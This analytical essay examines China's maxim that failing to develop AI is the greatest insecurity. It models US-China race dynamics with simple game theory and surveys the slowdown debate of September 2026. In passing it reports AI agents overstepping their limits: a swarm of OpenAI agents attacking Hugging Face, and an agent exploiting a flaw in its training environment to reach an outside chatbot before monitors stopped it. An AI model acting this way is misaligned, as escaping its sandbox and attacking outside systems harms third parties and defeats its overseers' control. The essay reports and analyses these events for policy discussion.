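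Weng (2025), a doctoral researcher at the Central Party School, asks in *从二阶防控到四阶规避* ("From Two-Stage Control to Four-Stage Avoidance") what an AI "Chernobyl" would look like and how rules could prevent it. He argues that earlier research treated AI like an ordinary social risk and neglected who is responsible for it and how its consequences would affect later generations. He wants the law to require a minimum level of safety, including transparent algorithms, safety thresholds, plans for the worst case and spare capacity to absorb failures. AI Safety in China reported in 2025 that a scholar at Tongji University wanted the state to treat existential risk from AI, meaning a threat to humanity's survival, as a matter of national security. Experts who had drafted a model AI law added whistleblower protections and widened its ethics reviews.

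Others fear that security concerns will dominate every subject they are applied to. Wang Jisi and the economist Zhang have made this objection to Chinese policy in general, and it applies to an AI law too. If every error by a chatbot became a security matter, officials would have reason to ban whatever they couldn't fully check. Xi's complaint about "overstretching" security doesn't support their objection, because he directed it at what other countries do to China.

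The two sides disagree mostly about timing. Waiting for a technology to mature before legislating makes sense if early mistakes can be corrected, as with most consumer products, but much less sense if the risk is an accident like Chernobyl, which a later law can't undo. A law could therefore set strict limits for the few irreversible dangers and leave the rest to experiment, much as Qing suggests. At a conference in November 2025, officials including a vice-minister of justice called for precise legal "red lines and high lines" for AI, according to China Daily (2025). It is hard to write a red line that would stop a company from doing something it wants to do.

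### Real priority or one side's slogan?

Officials' stated worries offer some evidence that the maxim reflects their real priority. Miao describes AI as a competition between countries as well as companies. He notes that four American firms planned to invest about $650 billion in 2026, while leading Chinese AI companies had each spent roughly 100 billion yuan the year before, and he proposes finding more money. Balanced wording is also easy to offer, since a leader can promise equal weight to development and security for years while his ministries reward growth.

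State media, however, also publish people who disagree that not developing is the greatest insecurity. In February 2026, China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026) carried an interview in which Zeng Yi argued that safety should be the top priority, under a headline ending "Better slow than sorry". The interviewer was a People's Daily commentator, though China Daily added that the views were not necessarily its own. That October, Hu (2026), in *失控事件频发，AI发展需要减速吗*, a Science and Technology Daily article on whether AI should slow down, concluded that it seemed unwise either to neglect safety or to focus on it too much. State newspapers would probably not print such views if the leadership had adopted the maxim as its line on AI.

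The maxim thus describes what the government has done about powerful models better than what it has decided. *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing* (Sheehan, 2024) found that safety was rising among Beijing's priorities but remained tied up with geopolitical competition and technological progress. Since then, the warnings have become much stronger, while the binding requirements on powerful models have changed less.

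Open models may force China to choose between safety and development. Chinese companies publish many of their best models for anyone to download, and a company can't recall a model after others have copied it. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China writes in the DigiChina forum that the risk of such releases grows with the models' power, but that their popularity gives China a rare chance to make other countries depend on its technology. Although Xi endorsed open source again in July, Schaefer expects more testing before release and stricter limits on what companies may publish. Arcesati mentions media reports that Beijing may restrict foreign access to some models, and says it isn't clear whether the motive is safety or a fear of losing know-how. The government would be sacrificing development for safety if it blocked a release because the model might escape control, but it would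 still be largely following the maxim if it wanted to keep the technology from rivals.

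## Does the maxim make an AI race more likely?

The maxim makes a race somewhat more likely, though it doesn't by itself commit China to one. A government that fears falling behind can still hold back if it trusts its rival to do the same, but the more it fears this, the more trust it needs. American politicians also fear that slowing down would hand the lead to China, and people in each country cite the other's fear as a reason not to slow down. When American AI executives called for a slowdown in September 2026, Chinese officials neither promised to join one nor ruled it out.

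### Two countries and three numbers

Race dynamics are the pressure on each competitor to move faster and take more risk because it expects the others to do so. A small model helps to work out when that pressure leads to a race. Two countries each choose once, without seeing the other's choice, whether to push ahead with the most powerful AI or hold back. If both hold back, both score 0. If only one pushes ahead, it gains G and the other loses L. Each country that pushes ahead also adds an expected loss C for both, equal to the added chance of a catastrophe times the damage to each country. For example, if pushing ahead adds a 1% chance of a catastrophe that would lower each country's score by 600, C is 6.

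| Outcome for one country | G=10, L=10, C=6 | G=4, L=10, C=6 | G=4, L=10, C=12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both restrain | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| It pushes alone | 4 | −2 | −8 |
| It restrains alone | −16 | −16 | −22 |
| Both push | −12 | −12 | −24 |

When G is 10 and C is 6, each country is better off pushing whatever its rival does. It gets 4 instead of 0 if the rival holds back, and −12 instead of −16 if the rival pushes. So both push and get −12, although both would get 0 if both held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Trust doesn't solve it, because a country certain that its rival would hold back would still do better by pushing.

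When G falls to 4, pushing alone yields −2, so each country restrains itself if it trusts the other to do the same. If it expects the other to push, it pushes too, because pushing then yields −12 and restraint yields −16. This is an assurance game, in which the same payoffs can lead to either mutual restraint or a race.

When C then rises to 12, restraint is always better. Even a country whose rival pushes loses less by staying behind (−22) than by pushing too (−24).

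These results depend on how G and L compare with C. Pushing is the better choice against a restrained rival only if G is larger than C, and against a pushing rival only if L is larger than C. The maxim is a claim that L is large. Taken literally, it also implies that L is larger than C, since it ranks failure to develop above every other danger, but it gives no estimate of C and isn't about G. It is therefore compatible with both the prisoner's dilemma and the assurance game, and someone who believes it can still prefer that both countries hold back.

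The maxim does raise the amount of trust that restraint requires. In the assurance game above, a country should restrain itself only if it thinks its rival is more than two-thirds likely to do so. This threshold is (L − C)/(L − G), so if L doubles to 20 and nothing else changes, it rises to seven-eighths. A government that accepts the maxim therefore needs better evidence of its rival's intentions before it slows down.

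The model leaves out much of the real competition. It has only two players, but Anthropic, as quoted in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, thinks a meaningful pause would need several well-funded laboratories in several countries. The players also move only once. Real governments choose repeatedly, which can sustain restraint even in a prisoner's dilemma if each side can see what the other did and respond. Finally, the players in the model know the payoffs. In reality nobody knows C, so Beijing and Washington might disagree about which game they are in.

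L is also smaller than the maxim implies if, as under the pause letter, a country holds back only its most powerful models.

### What research on AI races adds

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman built the best-known formal model of an AI race in "Racing to the Precipice", a 2013 report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. In the model, several teams of differing capability compete to build the first transformative AI. Each team chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, which is also its chance of avoiding disaster if it wins. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Enmity measures how much a team minds a rival's safe victory, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (as much as a disaster).

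Suppose everyone knows everyone's capability and the leader is ahead by d. If the leader chooses safety level s, the runner-up can overtake it by lowering its own safety to just below s − d. With enmity e, the runner-up values the leader's victory at (1 − e)s, so overtaking is worthwhile whenever s is greater than d/e. The leader therefore can't choose a safety level above d/e without giving the runner-up a reason to overtake. With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 1, the winner has a 30% chance of avoiding disaster. With the same lead and enmity of 0.5, the chance is 60%.

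Two of these results apply to China and the United States. A narrower lead makes the winner less safe, so China's progress in catching up raises the danger even if neither country becomes more reckless. Taken literally, the maxim also implies enmity of at least 1 when "not developing" means losing to a rival, because no disaster could then be worse than that loss.

Armstrong and his co-authors also found, to their surprise, that the danger grows when teams know more about each other's capabilities. This complicates the usual advice to build trust through openness. Evidence that a rival is being careful reduces the danger, but an inspection that looks for it may also reveal that the rival is close behind, which increases the danger.

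Later work has added time and cooperation. In "To Regulate or Not" (2020), The Anh Han and colleagues modelled a race in which players learn from whoever is doing well. If someone can win soon, those who ignore safety tend to win, which leaves society worse off. If winning takes longer, careful players can do better, and regulation isn't always needed. In "The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development" (2019), Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield described five conditions they thought would favour cooperation between companies. Three correspond to a small G, a small L and a large C. The other two are trust and a shared benefit from cooperating, which the small model above sets at zero.

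All these models assume that a race exists. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher on AI risk, questioned this in "The Most Dangerous Fiction" (2025). He argued that American talk of a race to superintelligence went beyond the evidence that China was in one, and that such talk could create a race and make cooperation harder. He is clearly right about the mechanism in the assurance game, where a false belief that the other side is pushing is enough to make a country push. It is less clear that the belief is still false in late 2026, now that Chinese models are only months behind.

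### "Whoever wins AI, wins"

Vice-President JD Vance told an AI summit in Paris on 11 February 2025 that the AI future would be won by building, not by hand-wringing about safety. In May, the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat asked him whether the government could pause AI if the technology became too dangerous. Vance said he didn't know, because if China didn't pause too, Americans could end up at the mercy of Chinese AI. On 23 July the White House published an AI plan, *Winning the Race*, which called "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" a national security imperative.

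Officials returned to the argument when American executives proposed a slowdown the following year. On 13 September 2026, President Trump replied that the United States was ahead of China and that "whoever wins AI, wins", according to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). Two days later, House Speaker Mike Johnson said a moratorium would mean losing the competitive edge to China. Qi (2026) also reports in *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to hold AI laboratories accountable for what they make but thought it important to stay ahead of China.

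Some of the companies that worry most about safety agree about China. In May 2026 Anthropic published a paper describing two scenarios for 2028, one in which America is far ahead in AI and one in which China is level with it. The paper argued that democracies must lead in AI and that Washington should make it harder for Chinese laboratories to obtain advanced chips. *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, an issue of the ChinAI newsletter on Chinese AI, challenges seven of the paper's assumptions. One is that transformative AI will arrive within two years, so only what governments do in that time will matter. Han's results suggest that this assumption is important because a short race rewards recklessness, which gives people who expect one more reason to cut corners.

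The American argument is more competitive than the Chinese maxim because only one country can win, whereas every country can develop at once. Trump's sentence implies a large G as well as a large L, which together produce a prisoner's dilemma. Vance's answer to Douthat fits the assurance game better, because his stated doubt was whether China would pause too. Chinese writers also discuss G, though. *A Reshaped World?*, by scholars at Huaqiao University, links leadership in AI to national power.

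Each side can use the other's slogans as evidence. Hu Xijin (2026), in *阿莫迪要让AI前沿减速成为束缚中国AI发展的牢笼* ("Amodei Wants to Turn an AI Slowdown into a Cage for China's AI"), cites the American slogan that everything is over if AI is lost to China. Hu, a former editor of the Global Times, takes it as a sign of Cold War hysteria and warns readers to stay on their guard. According to Sina, Trump said that only China was pleased by what he called a sick conspiracy against AI and data centres. An American who hears Chinese advisers put development first has more reason to expect China to push ahead, and a Chinese reader of Trump has more reason to expect the same of America. Both expectations lower the trust that the assurance game requires.

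American-led restrictions on technology add to the effect. Ng and Chan (2026), in *China's Xi calls for more global efforts to guide AI*, report that these restrictions have spurred China to build its own technology. In the model's terms, chip controls make restraint safer for the United States, because a rival without chips can't easily take advantage of it. But they also make China more afraid of being left behind and more suspicious of any American proposal to slow down.

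### The slowdown calls of September 2026

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on AI companies to improve their models more slowly. He gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026): AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors, and in July a swarm of OpenAI agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that a similar swarm might be able to take over the whole internet within 6–12 months.

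Amodei partly agrees with Zhou Hongyi about the 2023 pause letter. He thinks it made little sense at the time because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones. But he believes an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk now.

He proposed three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators the same sort of access as employees, which Anthropic immediately committed to doing. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance. He said pacing did not mean halting training. By December he had published a second essay. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists its legislative proposals, including a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over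 its own improvement.

The evaluators could supply some of the trust that the assurance game needs, at least among American companies. The rest of Amodei's essay made it harder to win China's trust. He wanted to slow down without giving up the American lead, called a Chinese lead a grave danger to the world, and asked Washington to keep restricting sales of chips and chipmaking equipment. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society, quoted by ABC News, asked what cooperation on safety would look like if the United States also limited China's access to computing power. The essay offers no good answer, because a government that agrees to slow down wants some assurance that it won't be left permanently behind.

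The first official Chinese reply was about hostility rather than speed. On 14 September Guo Jiakun, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would hamper the governance of AI (*Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun's Regular Press Conference on September 14, 2026*). Bloomberg then asked him to elaborate and to assess the risk of someone using AI to make biological weapons.

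Guo's answer on 15 September, in the ministry's transcript, was more substantial. He closely followed Xi's July speech on safeguards against loss of control and on giving development and security equal weight, and he pointed to the new AI Safety Governance Framework. In the part of the reply that Sina carries in Chinese, he added that a few countries or companies could hardly find an effective solution alone and that the United Nations should be the main channel. He did not mention biological weapons or say whether Chinese companies should slow down.

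Rao (2026), in *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*, reads the first reply as a rejection. It certainly rebuffed Amodei, but Guo didn't argue on either day that slowing down would be wrong, and he never used the maxim. He could easily have done so if the government had wanted to defend speed on principle. Rao also notes that the minister of state security had just listed six main risks from AI, including a threat to the country's political system.

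### Safety limits instead of a slowdown

Chinese commentators ranged from hostile to sympathetic. Global Times' *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026) treated the proposal as a bid for market dominance, noting that the same companies were still adding computing power and preparing to sell shares to the public. The experts whom Qi quotes went further, arguing that Americans on both sides of the slowdown debate wanted to contain China. If these experts see both speeding up and slowing down as containment, an American company couldn't reassure them by changing its pace.

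On 19 September the business magazine Caixin took a milder line in an editorial, *与其呼吁减速 不如严守AI安全底线* (2026) ("Rather Than Call for a Slowdown, Hold Firm to AI's Safety Limits"). It recommended technical safeguards and carefully designed rules, which would leave AI room for error now and let it go further later. China Daily's *AI needs a steering wheel more than it needs brakes* (2026) made a similar case four days later.

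Caixin's position is closer to Amodei's than the headline suggests. A firm safety limit would slow any company that can't yet meet it, and Amodei wants companies to take the time to make their models safe and have outsiders confirm it. The positions differ on dangers that nobody knows how to test for. Amodei would slow down while researchers work out how to do so, whereas a safety limit wouldn't stop anyone without a test.

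The warmest response came from a state newspaper. Economic Daily's *告别野蛮生长 AI降速并非坏事* (2026) ("Farewell to Wild Growth: Slowing AI Down Is Not a Bad Thing") argued on 26 September that slowing down isn't stagnation. Its Chinese example was that regulators had tightened the rules for robotics companies that want to list on the stock market. Those rules do restrain how companies raise money, but they don't limit how powerful their models become.

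Hu Dingkun surveyed the dispute in Science and Technology Daily on 1 October, beginning with an incident on 20 September. An OpenAI agent assigned to identify the author of a blog post had found a flaw in its closed training environment and used it to reach an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitors raised the alarm within 12 minutes, staff ended the training run after two and a half hours, and the company paused training of its newest model for the second time in three months. Anthropic had paused some of its own training for weeks. Hu described a disagreement among Americans about slowing down, between Amodei and his supporters and sceptics such as Nvidia's Jensen Huang, who calls the choice between safety and speed a false one. He quoted no Chinese scientist, company or official, and did not report what anyone thought China should do.

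The pauses are better evidence about the payoffs than most of the arguments are. Two leading American companies stopped some training without waiting for Chinese laboratories to stop too, which suggests they didn't expect to lose their lead by pausing for a few weeks. But they stopped only briefly, and after accidents. An analyst quoted by ifeng suggested a stricter test of Anthropic's sincerity would be whether it would postpone its stock market listing or give up the main stage of training for six months.

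China's most senior AI advisers don't all share Economic Daily's view. At a forum in Hong Kong on 2 December, Gao Wen, who sits on a national advisory committee on AI strategy, said that "development is paramount" and opposed restrictions that would hinder AI because of "one concern or another". *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026), which relies on a South China Morning Post report, adds that Gao wanted regulators to focus on making systems trustworthy. Gao's priority is close to the maxim's, but he was an adviser at a public forum and announced no policy.

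These responses suggest that China probably won't slow down merely because American executives ask. They don't show whether it would slow down in return for American restraint, because nobody had offered any that bound the United States. Trump and Johnson had both rejected a slowdown within days of Amodei's essay. A country will race if its rival does in both the prisoner's dilemma and the assurance game, so China's conduct that autumn is consistent with either. We could tell which game applies only if the United States made a credible commitment to hold back.

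Huang Jingyang, a scholar at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen, doubts that the two governments could reach a binding agreement, because verification is difficult and would affect each country's control of its own technology. In an October interview with the journal Wenhua Zongheng, he expected voluntary steps at most, such as warning each other about misuse and unusual incidents and letting scientists meet. These steps would not slow either country's AI development, but honest reports of accidents might bring the two sides' estimates of C closer together.

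### Is China in a different race?

Some Chinese commentators think the American picture of a race is wrong because China competes mainly over applications. Hu Xijin compares American AI to an enormous head on a stunted body. Chinese AI, he says, has developed inside factories, offices and shops that use cheap models for practical work. If he is right, China has less to gain from being first to a more powerful model (a smaller G), and could accept limits on the most advanced training while losing little of what it wants.

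However, Chinese companies are also trying to build the most powerful models. Hu himself puts their models level with the best American ones or three to six months behind. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which it called the world's largest open-source model. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. In September ifeng saw no sign that DeepSeek or Zhipu, two of Moonshot's Chinese competitors, were slowing down. The emphasis on applications may also be partly due to the shortage of advanced chips, in which case it could fade if the shortage eased.

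Applications are not necessarily a safer field either. The most useful applications are increasingly agents, which become more useful as the models behind them improve. Hu writes that the risks of agents are growing at least as fast as their usefulness, and that people he knows install one popular agent on a separate computer so that it can't access their bank passwords.
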